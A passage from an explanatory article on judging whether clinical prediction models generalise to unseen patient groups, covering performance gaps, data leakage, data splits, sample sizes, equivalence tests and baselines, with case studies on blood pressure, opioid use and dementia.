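An evaluator who had only the first two rows would probably choose the intensive-care model. Its error fell slightly on surgical patients, whereas the surgical model's error rose by more than 7 mmHg on intensive-care patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues also thought at this stage that the intensive-care data produced models that generalise better.

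The intensive-care model's error of 14.87 mmHg on surgical patients is poor, because predicting their median blood pressure for every patient gives an error of 14.88. The model was practically no more accurate than that single value, yet its performance gap was still negative. Tests on the outside datasets revealed this weakness, with errors above 35 mmHg on three of the four.

Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain all of this. The Sensors recordings come from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that also supplied the model's training data. Average systolic pressure is about 11 mmHg higher in Sensors, which makes the task harder. But if the readings are roughly normally distributed, predicting the training average for everyone in Sensors would give an error of only about 20 mmHg, while the model's error was 35.66 mmHg. Another team had prepared the Sensors recordings,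 using 5-second segments instead of 10-second ones. Differences in how the two teams processed the signal seem a more likely cause.

The surgical model also has a negative gap, on the BCG dataset. The people in BCG are 34 years old on average, and their blood pressure varies less than that of the surgical patients (a standard deviation of 15 mmHg against 19), so it is probably easier to predict. On UCI, the same model has a gap of +12.35. If Moulaeifard and colleagues had tested the model on only one outside dataset, their conclusion would have depended on which one they used.

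Neither model was accurate enough for clinical use, even on patients from the same source as its training data. The surgical model's error of 12.70 mmHg was only about 2 mmHg lower than the error from always predicting the median, and a standard for cuffless devices from the engineering body IEEE rates errors above 7 mmHg as unsuitable for clinical use. The paper also reports same-source errors below 10 mmHg, but these come from tests on people whose other recordings were in the training data.

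Moulaeifard and colleagues suspected that differences in the distribution of blood pressure caused much of the error on outside datasets. They retrained the models, giving more weight to recordings with blood pressures that were common in the target dataset. Systolic error on the outside datasets fell by 2.66 mmHg on average, but only 40 of the 72 systolic and diastolic results improved. The intensive-care model's error fell from 40.60 to 27.03 on UCI but rose from 35.66 to 45.75 on PPGBP. The reweighting was useful for some datasets but left much of the error unexplained.

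### Opioid use after surgery

A model from Stanford had a much smaller gap when tested in another health system. It uses patients' demographics, diagnoses, procedures, test results and drugs to predict who will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested it on 8,301 Stanford patients and 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The AUC was 0.74 at Stanford and 0.70 among veterans, a gap of +0.04.

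They then retrained the model on 80% of the veterans and tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 0.82, or 0.12 higher than the Stanford version's. The Stanford version therefore ranked veterans much less accurately than a model trained on their records could, which the gap of 0.04 didn't show. Veterans seem to have been easier to rank than Stanford patients, and this hid most of the shortfall. The retrained version was also trained on nearly ten times as many patients, so the difference of 0.12 isn't due only to the change of population. The reason for the difference hardly matters to a veterans' hospital choosing between the two models.

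Another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when more of the patients a model flags have the outcome. Averaged over patient subgroups, the Stanford model's score rose from 0.37 at Stanford to 0.53 among veterans. But a random ranking scores about as high as the outcome rate, which rose from 15% to 34%, so the model's score fell from about 2.5 times the random score to about 1.5 times.

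The results by patient history can mislead in a similar way. The AUC was 0.63 among veterans who had received opioids in the year before surgery and 0.68 among those who hadn't, both lower than the 0.70 for all veterans together. The overall AUC is higher because many of the pairs it counts consist of one patient with earlier prescriptions and one without. Those pairs are easier to rank, since earlier prescriptions make later ones more likely. A surgeon who sees mostly patients with earlier prescriptions should expect an AUC of 0.63.

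### Cognitive decline in two cohorts

The veterans' results changed direction between two measures of ranking. The same can happen with two measures of error, as Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026) found in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*. They predicted the yearly change in a person's score on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, using data from two research cohorts, ADNI (1,237 participants) and OASIS-3 (662 participants). The average age was about 71 in both, but 77% of OASIS-3 participants were cognitively healthy at the start, compared with 37% in ADNI.

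They reported R² as well as the mean absolute error. R² compares a model's squared error with the variance of the outcome in the test group. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the group's average for everyone, and a negative value means they are worse. The table shows models trained on ADNI and tested first on new ADNI participants, then on OASIS-3.

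| Inputs | Mean absolute error | Gap | R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans only | 0.52 → 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.21 → −0.02 | +0.23 |
| Everything except brain scans | 0.42 → 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.39 → 0.28 | +0.11 |
| Both | 0.41 → 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.41 → 0.31 | +0.10 |

For all three models, the error shrank in the new cohort, OASIS-3, while R² fell. The model that used only brain scans lost all its predictive value, but its mean absolute error still fell by a fifth. Most OASIS-3 participants were healthy and changed little from year to year, so even a poor prediction had a small error. A model trained on OASIS-3 scans had an error of 0.30 there, well below the 0.41.

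In the opposite direction, from OASIS-3 to ADNI, the mean absolute error exaggerates the loss in performance. A model trained on OASIS-3 with all inputs had an error of 0.24 on OASIS-3 and 0.45 on ADNI, nearly double, but its R² only fell from 0.42 to 0.35. The ADNI model transfers far better than the OASIS-3 model by mean absolute error, but slightly worse by R².

R² can also mislead, because it falls when a group's outcomes vary less, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Reporting R² with the size of the errors and the spread of outcomes in each group lets readers see whether a lower R² comes from larger errors or less varied outcomes.

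OASIS-3 also allows a test on a condition nearly absent from its data. Only 12 OASIS-3 participants had mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia, compared with 607 in ADNI. When Hüppi and colleagues applied the OASIS-3 model to ADNI, it predicted decline for 30% of the people with mild cognitive impairment who improved. It usually predicted the direction of change correctly for healthy participants and those with Alzheimer's disease.

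Errors in both directions of the test were larger for older people, men and people who were already impaired. Hüppi and colleagues interpret the larger errors in impaired people as a sign that the model is less useful in advanced disease. They may be right, but almost any model would make smaller errors for healthy people, because their scores barely change.

### Training on one age group or sex and testing on another

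Comparing a transferred model with one trained on the unseen group avoids this problem, because both are tested on the same patients. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, using brain scans, cognitive tests and other data to recognise Alzheimer's disease in 2,095 people. Neural networks have changed since then, but the study is still one of the clearest comparisons by age and sex.

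A network trained on men had an AUC of 0.928 on women, while one trained on women had 0.942, a small but real difference. Age mattered far more. A network trained on people over 80 had an AUC of 0.825 on people under 65, while one trained on people under 65 had 0.935. Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups' data were, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The distance was 0.17 between men and women and 0.42 between the youngest and oldest groups, consistent with the larger AUC gap for age.

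They repeated the comparison for schizophrenia and for estimating a healthy person's age from a brain scan. In nearly every case, a model trained on the target group did better than one trained on another group. Four of the five exceptions were in the schizophrenia data, which covered only 1,019 people, and the fifth was for the roughly 28 Asian participants in the Alzheimer's data. A model trained on so few people is a weak standard of comparison.

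Adding a small amount of data from the target group to the training set improved performance considerably. When Wang and colleagues added a tenth of that group's data and weighted it suitably, their best models reached an AUC above 0.95 for Alzheimer's disease in every group. In some cases these models beat ones trained on the target group alone, because they had also been trained on the larger source group.

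Training on the missing patients does not always close the gap. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) selected training sets from 35,884 images of skin lesions, one per patient, varying the proportions of men and women or of younger and older patients. They trained networks to classify each lesion as benign or malignant, then tested the networks on a balanced set of patients.

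The networks' performance by sex largely followed the training data. They classified lesions best in the sex they were trained on, and including men improved the results for men even when most of the training images came from women. But the networks were most accurate in younger patients whatever the age mix of the training set, and their performance declined across the older groups.

This suggests that older patients' lesions are harder for these networks to classify, regardless of which patients are in the training data. A developer who finds a performance gap between patients aged 50 and patients over 75 might therefore collect more records from older patients and see little change. Raumanns and colleagues also tested their networks on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and 1,011 images from Italy taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Both overall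 performance and the differences between groups changed, so even a pattern that persists however the training set is changed may not hold for another camera or clinic.

### Tables with almost no difference between subgroups

A model can perform similarly across subgroups in one patient population but not in another. Developers often publish nearly equal results by sex, age or ethnicity, but these are weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. In the opioid study, Naderalvojoud and colleagues found no differences in AUC between subgroups at Stanford. Among veterans, the same model had an AUC of 0.68 for patients without earlier opioid prescriptions and 0.63 for those with them.

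We can't tell from the Stanford table whether the differences found among veterans were absent at Stanford, or whether the 8,301 test patients there, divided into subgroups, were too few to reveal them. With 397,150 veterans, even a difference between 0.68 and 0.69 (for patients with and without depression) was statistically significant, although it would hardly affect treatment.

The veterans' results were still fairly uniform, with an average AUC of 0.69 across subgroups and a standard deviation of 0.01. But the original model performed far less well than it could have for nearly all of these groups, and retraining raised the AUC in most subgroups. Someone looking only for differences between subgroups might have missed this.

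Raumanns and colleagues mention a similar result for a skin-cancer network already on the market. Its training data included more men than women, but when Sies and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of both in 2022, they found no statistically significant difference between the sexes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test with a small sample can miss a real difference, so readers need the confidence interval for the difference as well as the accuracy for each sex.

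### Patterns across the studies

The comparisons below put each gap next to something else that was possible for the same unseen patients.

| Prediction and unseen group | Home → unseen group | Gap | Alternative for the unseen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission, patients in other schizophrenia trials | Balanced accuracy 0.60 → 0.54 | +0.06 | Guessing: 0.50 |
| Blood pressure, intensive-care model on surgical patients | Error 15.47 → 14.87 mmHg | −0.60 | Surgical patients' median: 14.88 |
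| Prolonged opioid use, US veterans | AUC 0.74 → 0.70 | +0.04 | Retrained model: 0.82 |
| Cognitive decline from brain scans, OASIS-3 | Error 0.52 → 0.41 points a year | −0.11 | Model trained on OASIS-3: 0.30 |
| Alzheimer's disease, model from over-80s on under-65s | AUC at least 0.92 → 0.825 | At least +0.09 | Model trained on under-65s: 0.935 |

The gap is a reliable warning only in the last row. In the other four rows it is small or negative, yet the model either barely beats a trivial prediction or performs much worse than one trained on the right patients. The geriatric ward's gap of +1 mg/dL is similar to the gaps in those four rows, but also to those of the schizophrenia models that held up reasonably well between a first episode and established illness.

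Results for a single model also vary widely from one unseen group to the next. The surgical blood-pressure model's gap ranged from −2.65 to +12.35 mmHg, and the schizophrenia models scored between 0.48 and 0.61 when tested on another trial. The ISARIC 4C model's AUC hardly varied between UK regions, but the data from those regions all covered the same disease in the same country and came from the same data-collection project.

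Models tend to lose more performance when the new population differs more from the one they were trained on. Wang and colleagues saw this with age and sex, and Moulaeifard and colleagues found that the surgical model's error tended to rise as the distribution of blood pressure moved further from that in its training data. The names of the populations predict the loss less reliably. Chekroud and colleagues found that models transferred poorly even between their most similar trials, and the intensive-care model failed on recordings from the same database as its training data.

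Models with fewer inputs performed well on new patient groups in several of these studies. Hüppi and colleagues cut their model from 83 inputs to the 15 most useful, and the reduced version did about as well in the other cohort as the full one. Together with the schizophrenia results, this is decent evidence for trimming inputs when a study has few patients. The evidence for using fewer inputs in general is weaker, because the models with all the inputs did best in Nastl and Hardt's much larger datasets.

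### Selective publication

Published performance gaps are probably smaller, on average, than the gaps in all tests, published or not. Suppose a different team had tested each of the 20 pairs of schizophrenia trials. Three teams would have found a model that beat chance, and the best would have reported a balanced accuracy of 0.61. If only those three had published, a reader would have found three successful external validations and no failures.

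Chekroud and colleagues avoided this by registering their study design and outcome measure in 2016, before publishing in 2024, and by reporting every pair. Readers can therefore see that the three successes were scattered among adult trials and did not consistently recur under other definitions of recovery.

Selection can also happen inside a paper. The abstract by Moulaeifard and colleagues gives systolic errors on outside datasets of 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg. The paper's full table, which covers nine training sets and four outside datasets, gives errors of 10.05 to 44.92 mmHg. A reader who compares a new model with the abstract's range would be using a standard that most of the paper's own models did not meet.

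Selection can also inflate the internal score, which makes the gap look larger than the change of population alone would justify. A developer who tries many versions of a model and reports the one with the best internal score has probably picked one that scored well partly by luck. Its score will tend to drop on any new patients, even those similar to the original group. To compare a new gap with published ones, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many models and test groups the researchers tried, and whether they chose which to report before or after seeing the results.

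## Choosing the unseen groups, splitting the data and setting the margin

An evaluator who chooses the test groups after seeing the results can nearly always find one in which the model did well. To prevent this, the evaluator should write down the groups, the data split and the acceptable error before running the model on any test patient.

### Choosing the groups

Evaluators should first write down which patients the model will make predictions for. For the geriatric ward, that is everyone over 75, including people too ill to have joined a research study. Riley and colleagues advise evaluators to find test data that match the intended patients and record each input as doctors would have it when they use the model. Easily obtained data often don't meet both conditions. For example, a model for use before surgery should be tested without any inputs from the operation.

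How much a poor result matters depends on where the model will be used. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish between hospitals that built the model and hospitals that adopt it from elsewhere. A hospital that built the model and will keep using it on the same kind of patient can tolerate poor predictions for unusual patients, provided it can recognise them. An adopting hospital needs good predictions for patients unlike those the model was built on, because those are the patients it treats.

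The groups worth testing differ from the development population in a way that could plausibly affect the prediction. For the glucose model, such differences include age, kidney disease (which slows the removal of insulin from the blood) and steroid treatment (which raises glucose).

Combinations of characteristics need their own tests, because averages over larger groups can hide large errors in them. Suppose the ward tests the model on 1,000 patients over 75, half of them women, and 80 of the women have diabetes. If the model's average error is 25 mg/dL for the women with diabetes and 12 mg/dL for everyone else, the overall average is only 13 mg/dL. Even a breakdown by sex shows only 14 mg/dL for women and 12 mg/dL for men.

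But an evaluator can't test every combination. Four age bands, two sexes and three health states already make 24 groups, most of them small, and about one in twenty 95% confidence intervals misses the true value by chance. It is better to name a handful of groups in advance, with a reason for each, and to label findings in any others as exploratory.

### Measuring how different a group is

Patients held out from the same study are usually a weak test, whatever they are called. They met the same entry criteria and the same staff measured them with the same equipment, so they are new patients from the development population. The held-out patients in GlucoBench were of this kind.

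An evaluator can check this with a membership model, which predicts whether a patient comes from the development data or the test data. If its AUC is near 0.5, the two sets of patients are practically indistinguishable. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) applied this check to a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Their membership model used the outcome and all the diagnostic model's inputs, including D-dimer, a blood test that is often abnormal when there is a clot.

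| Sample | Setting | Patients | With thrombosis | Abnormal D-dimer | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | 69% | |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 72% | 0.56 |
| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 52% | 0.68 |

A good result in the first validation sample shows little more than cross-validation would, even though the patients came from a separate dataset. The care setting was a poor guide to how much patients differed from those in the development data. The second sample came from primary care, as the development data did, yet it was slightly easier to distinguish from the development data than the secondary-care sample was.

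Debray and colleagues also compared the mean and spread of the diagnostic model's predictions, expressed as log-odds. The spread was similar in the development and validation 1 samples, at 1.45 in one and 1.47 in the other, which agrees with the low membership AUC. This comparison is easy to make, but it only detects differences in inputs the model gives weight to.

When the groups are defined by age, the membership model should leave out age. With age included, it would separate patients over 75 from patients aged 40 to 64 perfectly, and its AUC of 1 would only reflect how the groups were defined. Without age, the model shows whether the older patients also differ in weight, medication and last glucose reading. The evaluator can also add characteristics that the prediction model doesn't use. For example, the membership model in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*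 included gender alongside the outcomes and predictors.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that membership models are usually linear, so they miss differences in combinations of inputs, and that each new test dataset requires access to the development data again. They propose using an autoencoder instead, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct patients' data. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual each patient is. The developer trains it once and can then share it without sharing any records.

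Scoring each patient also lets the evaluator report performance separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did this with Dutch heart registry data for a model that predicts death after catheter-based heart-valve replacement. In some settings, the model performed poorly overall but did as well for some subgroups as it had where it was developed. In others, its overall performance was acceptable even though it failed in a subgroup to a clinically relevant degree. Poor performance on familiar patients is more worrying because a change in case mix can't explain it. However, the score is based only on the model's inputs, so it can't detect a change in how they relate to the outcome.

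### Splitting the data

The split determines what the training and test data have in common, and therefore what the test can show.

| Split by | What training and test data may share | What the error describes |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The same patients, even adjacent measurements | More records from known patients |
| Patient | Hospital, equipment and kind of patient | Fresh patients from the development population |
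| Group | Hospital and equipment | Patients of a new kind |
| Site | Kind of patient | Patients at a new hospital |

The performance gap compares two of these figures. The error on the development population should come from a split by patient, and the error on the unseen group from a split by group, site or both. A split by record is appropriate only if the model will be used on people whose earlier records were in its training data. Even then, the evaluator should train the model on the earlier records and test it on the later ones.

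A split by group can go wrong if the evaluator applies it to records instead of people. In a database that spans fifteen years, the same woman may appear at 62 and again at 76. If her earlier visits go into the training data and her later ones into the test data, she isn't an unseen patient.

### Repeated measurements of one person

When the same person is in both the training and test sets, a model can do well by learning what is typical of that person. Suppose a man's glucose is always about 160 mg/dL, for reasons none of the inputs capture. A flexible model trained on four of his visits can learn to associate his combination of weight, age and medication with 160. It will then predict his fifth visit well, but what it learned about him won't help it predict glucose for other people.

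Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, measured how much this matters. The paper is about patient world models, which are meant to simulate how a patient's condition will develop, but its experiment is deliberately simple. It uses recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people, with and without Parkinson's disease, as they walk. Each model sees 1.28 seconds of a recording and forecasts a segment of about a third of a second that comes shortly afterwards. Cutting 306 recordings into overlapping windows gave 51,129 examples.

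Subramanian split these examples in three ways. The first assigned windows at random. The second kept the same people and recordings on both sides of the split, but no moment of any recording appeared on both. The third kept each person entirely on one side. The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the training data, so 0 is perfect.

| Model | Random windows | No overlap in time | Unseen patients |
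|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a network for sequences) | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| MLP (a plain neural network) | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |

The GRU's error rose by 60% from the first split to the third, and less than a quarter of that rise came from removing the overlap. The test windows had not simply become harder, because a carry-forward forecast, which learns nothing from other people's data, had almost the same error under all three splits (2.92, 2.92 and 2.93). The split also changed how the models ranked. The GRU had clearly the lowest error on random windows but only the third lowest on unseen patients.

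To test whether the model was recognising the person or only the recording, Subramanian took the 54 people with more than one recording and kept the whole test recording out of training, but allowed in another recording of the same person. The GRU's error was 0.156, compared with 0.218 when training included no recordings of that person. Training on another recording of the person therefore helped, but the data can't show whether the model had learned the person's gait or the conditions under which that person was recorded.

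Leakage of this kind also distorts the performance gap. The 165 people came from three studies with different protocols and average ages from 60 to 71. When Subramanian trained the GRU on two studies and tested it on the third, its error was 0.215, about 0.02 higher than the 0.196 for unseen patients from the same mix of studies. An evaluator who had used the random-window figure of 0.123 instead would have reported a gap of 0.09 and attributed it to the change of study. If the training data had accidentally included people from the third study, the gap would have been too small. These effect sizes are for forecasting a fraction of a second ahead and will differ for other tasks.

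Research on estimating blood pressure from the pulse waveform shows how leakage can mislead a field. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) reviews PPG2ABP, a model with a published systolic error of 5.73 mmHg. Researchers who later read its code found that it split overlapping ten-second windows at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Two newer models have published errors of about 2 mmHg, and neither team reported keeping patients separate. A team that held out one person at a time for testing got an error of 9.43 mmHg. These studies used different data, so leakage may not account for the whole difference. But the review also describes a benchmark by González and colleagues that compared both kinds of split on public datasets. With patients kept separate, most models did only modestly better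 than predicting the training average for everyone, and some did no better.

Data preparation can leak information from the test patients into the model, even when no patient is in both the training and test sets. This happens if a developer rescales the inputs using the average of the whole dataset, or selects inputs by their relation to the outcome in all patients. Both steps must use only the training patients.

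### Leaving out one site or group at a time

Testing on a single held-out hospital gives only one result, which may be unusually good or bad by chance. With records from many hospitals, the developer can hold out each one in turn, as the ISARIC 4C team did with UK regions. *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models* (Takada, Nijman and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to models that predict heart failure, using data from 871,687 people in 225 English general practices.

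Their basic eight-input model had an average AUC of 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.804 to 0.812. That interval is for the average over all practices. The prediction interval for a single new practice, which also allows for differences between practices, was 0.756 to 0.852. The ratio of observed to expected cases averaged 0.95, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 1.41, so a doctor who adopts the model could see a third fewer cases than it predicts, or 40% more. Takada and colleagues also tried a version with 66 coefficients instead of eight, but it ranked patients no better and its results varied more between practices.

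The same rotation works for age bands, but only the round that leaves out the oldest band is relevant to the geriatric ward, because the model then has to extrapolate. If the developer leaves out people aged 50 to 54 instead, the model can interpolate between younger and older patients. Each round also tests a slightly different model, so the rotation measures how well the method of building models works on unseen groups. The final model, built on all the patients, still has to be tested on new ones.

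### Pretraining data and tuning

Many newer models start from a network that another organisation has trained on a large collection of images, signals or records. Even if a developer keeps training and test patients completely separate in their own data, some of the test patients' data may have been in that collection.

This is easy to overlook because medical datasets with different names often contain the same patients. Potail and colleagues trace a popular blood-pressure dataset, UCI, to an intensive-care database called MIMIC-II, and another, PulseDB, to MIMIC-III and a Korean surgical database, VitalDB. A network pretrained on MIMIC-III and tested on PulseDB would therefore probably be tested on some of the patients in its pretraining data. The evaluator should ask for a list of the pretraining sources and trace each test dataset back to the hospital it came from. If no list exists,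 the safest test uses records collected after the pretraining ended. An evaluator without such records should describe the group as possibly seen.

Tuning a model on the unseen group inflates its score there, just as picking the best of many versions inflates an internal score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the glucose model on the patients over 75. If all 20 have a true error of 13 mg/dL and each measured error has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest measured error will average about 12.1 mg/dL when the measurements are independent. In practice the bias would be smaller, because the versions share test patients.

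Subramanian chose between versions of the model using a separate set of training participants, so that no test participant influenced the choice. The developer of the glucose model could tune it on people aged 65 to 75, who are also outside the development population, and keep those over 75 for a single final test.

### Setting the largest acceptable error and gap

The acceptable error should depend on how doctors use the prediction. Standards for blood-pressure devices commonly require an average difference from the reference of no more than about 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of no more than about 8 mmHg. Potail and colleagues point out that a mean absolute error can't be checked against these limits, so an evaluator should find out which measure a limit uses before collecting results.

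A second invented model predicts HbA1c, a blood test result, given as a percentage, that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months. The ward's doctors decide that predictions would be useful with an MAE of up to 0.60 percentage points, so this is the largest acceptable error. They also decide that an increase in MAE of less than 0.05 points over the development population would not change how they use the model, so 0.05 points is the largest acceptable gap, or margin.

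The ward needs both the limit on the error and the margin. The limit rules out a model that is equally poor in every group. The margin lets the ward check a developer's claim that the model works as well in old people as in the patients it was built on. If the errors are normally distributed, an MAE of 0.53 can still mean that predictions for about 13% of patients are off by more than a full point, so the doctors may also want to limit the share of large errors.

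### How many patients

Suppose the MAE is 0.50 in the development population and 0.53 in the unseen group, a gap of 0.03, and the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. If we ignore the uncertainty in the development estimate, the standard error of the gap is 0.4/√n for n unseen patients, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap.

| Unseen patients | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the MAE |
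|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.08, or −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.02, or 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

With 100 patients, the ward can't rule out an error above its limit of 0.60, let alone a gap above 0.05. With sixteen times as many patients, the interval is still a quarter as wide. If the development estimate also came from just 1,600 patients, the interval for the gap would widen from ± 0.02 to about ± 0.03.

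The sample size in the formula is the number of patients, not records. If the 1,600 errors came from 400 people with four visits each, and any two errors from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, they would estimate the average error only about as precisely as 640 independent errors. The evaluator can avoid treating them as independent by averaging each person's errors first and then averaging over people.

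The number of patients needed depends on the performance measure. Archer, Snell and colleagues give formulas for models that predict a quantity in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*. For a blood-pressure model with an R² of 0.5, 31 patients are enough to estimate the average difference between predicted and observed pressure to within about 5 mmHg, but estimating R² to within 0.05 takes 769 patients.

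A common rule of thumb for testing predicted risks is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show why that can be too few. They simulated 100 validations of the ISARIC 4C Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and assumed that the model's risks were exactly right. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed rates still ranged from about 0 to 30%. They calculated that estimating the model's ranking and calibration reasonably precisely would require at least 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome.

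These numbers apply to each group the evaluator wants to judge separately. An age band may need more patients, because Riley and colleagues found that a narrower case mix raised the number needed to check calibration.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with a gap of zero. In the HbA1c example, a gap of 0.03 is "not significant" with 100 patients, because the interval includes zero, but "significant" with 1,600, because the interval excludes it. The first result doesn't show that performance is equal, since the interval extends to 0.11, more than twice the margin. The larger study gives stronger evidence that the gap is small, because its interval extends only to 0.05.

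An equivalence test turns the assumption round. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator claims equivalence only if the data contradict that. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level:

- Could the gap be +0.05 or more? With 1,600 patients, the observed gap lies (0.05 − 0.03)/0.01 = 2 standard errors below the margin. That is more than the 1.645 required, so the answer is no.
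- Could the gap be −0.05 or less? The observed gap lies (0.03 + 0.05)/0.01 = 8 standard errors above that value, so again the answer is no.

The ward can then conclude that the two errors differ by less than 0.05. With 100 patients, the observed gap is only half a standard error below the upper margin, so the ward can't conclude this. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05 gives the same result. A ward that cares only about the model getting worse needs only the first test, which is then called a non-inferiority test.

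The 90% interval from 100 patients runs from about −0.04 to just under 0.10. The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who had already seen this interval could choose a margin of 0.10 and claim equivalence.

Showing equivalence also takes more patients than many evaluators expect. If the true gap is zero, about 550 patients give an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05. If the true gap is 0.03, the same chance requires about 2,500 patients, and a study of 1,600 fails about one time in three even though the true gap is within the margin.

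In Subramanian's comparison of two models on unseen patients, the confidence interval was more informative than the p-value. The MLP and the Transformer had errors of 0.1769 and 0.1766, with a p-value of 0.29. A study too small to detect a difference could have produced the same p-value. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.004, which puts the difference at no more than about 2% of either model's error, so the two models performed similarly.

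### When a group is too small to judge

An evaluator with a fixed dataset can use the same formulas to calculate the width of the interval before running the model. If the 100 patients over 75 are too few to answer the question, it is better to know before paying for the data.

The best remedy for a group that is too small is to add patients, for example from several hospitals. Another is to merge groups, but the evaluation then measures only the average performance across the merged group. An average over everyone above 65 may mostly describe people of 68, so the evaluator should merge only groups for which doctors would make the same decision, and should write the rule down beforehand. Takada and colleagues had practices with as few as three heart-failure patients, too few to judge the model in one such practice, but by combining all 225 practices they could estimate how well the model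 would perform in a new one.

Adding test patients reduces only part of the uncertainty in a validation result. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, divide this uncertainty into a part that comes from the limited test sample and a part that comes from the model, whose predictions are also uncertain. If the model's part is larger, the money may be better spent on improving the model. Which part is larger can differ between calibration and clinical usefulness, so they recommend reporting both parts for every measure.

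A few patients can be enough to show that a model fails. If the HbA1c model is off by 0.90 on average in 25 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% interval is roughly 0.65 to 1.15, entirely above the limit of 0.60. With so few patients, it is much harder to show that a model passes. When the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the evaluator should report the interval and call the result inconclusive. The hospital can then run the model in the background, without showing doctors its predictions, until enough patients in that group have known outcomes.

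## Comparing the model with a single input

A model is useful to the geriatric ward only if it predicts better than the doctors can without it. Doctors could, for example, assume that a patient's glucose will stay the same. An evaluator can check whether the model does better by comparing it with simple predictions like this, called baselines, on the same unseen patients.

### Which baselines to use

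The simplest baseline predicts the same value for every patient. For mean absolute error (MAE), that value should be the median outcome in the development population, because no other single value has a smaller average absolute error there. For squared error it should be the mean, and for predicted risk, the share of development patients who had the outcome.

Using only the development patients, the evaluator next fits a separate prediction from each input, such as weight or age, and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation as the baseline. Choosing it on the unseen patients would favour the baseline, just as tuning a model on them favours the model. The evaluator should also keep inputs such as age as numbers. A baseline that uses only whether a patient is over 65 treats people of 66 and 90 alike, so it is usually easier to beat than one that uses age itself.

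Age and sex together make another baseline. Nearly every patient record contains them, and they predict so many outcomes that a model with hundreds of inputs may get most of its accuracy from them.

When doctors measure a quantity repeatedly, the last value is often the hardest simple baseline to beat. The carry-forward baseline uses that value unchanged as its prediction, so it needs no fitting. A fitted version moves unusually high and low values part of the way towards the average, because they are partly due to chance. The development data determine how far to move them.

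The final baseline is a clinical score that doctors already use, such as SCORE2. The evaluator applies it exactly as published, since the hospital wants to know whether the new model is better than its current tool.

Every baseline has to predict outcomes for the same patients as the model. If 50 of the unseen patients have no recorded weight, the evaluator must treat them the same way for every method, either leaving them out or filling in the missing weights. Otherwise one method may be tested on patients whose outcomes are easier to predict.

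### Skill and its interval

Skill is the share of a baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − model error / baseline error

A skill of 25% means the model's error is a quarter lower than the baseline's. At zero the model is no better than the baseline, and below zero it is worse.

Suppose the hospital runs three baselines alongside the glucose model. The model's errors are still 12 mg/dL in patients aged 40 to 64 and 13 mg/dL in those over 75.

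| Baseline | Baseline error, 40–64 | Baseline error, over 75 | Model's skill, 40–64 | Model's skill, over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24 | 20 | 50% | 35% |
| Age and sex | 23 | 21 | 48% | 38% |
| Last reading | 16 | 13 | 25% | 0% |

The model's error rises by only 1 mg/dL in the older patients, but its skill compared with repeating the last reading falls from 25% to zero, so it is no more accurate than the reading the ward already has. These patients' glucose changed less between visits, which made the last reading a better predictor for them.

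In the older patients, the age-and-sex baseline does worse than the constant because it extends a trend from people under 65 to people over 75. The model's skill is higher against this baseline (38%) than against the constant (35%) only because the baseline predicts poorly in this group. An evaluator should therefore judge the model by its skill against the strongest baseline.

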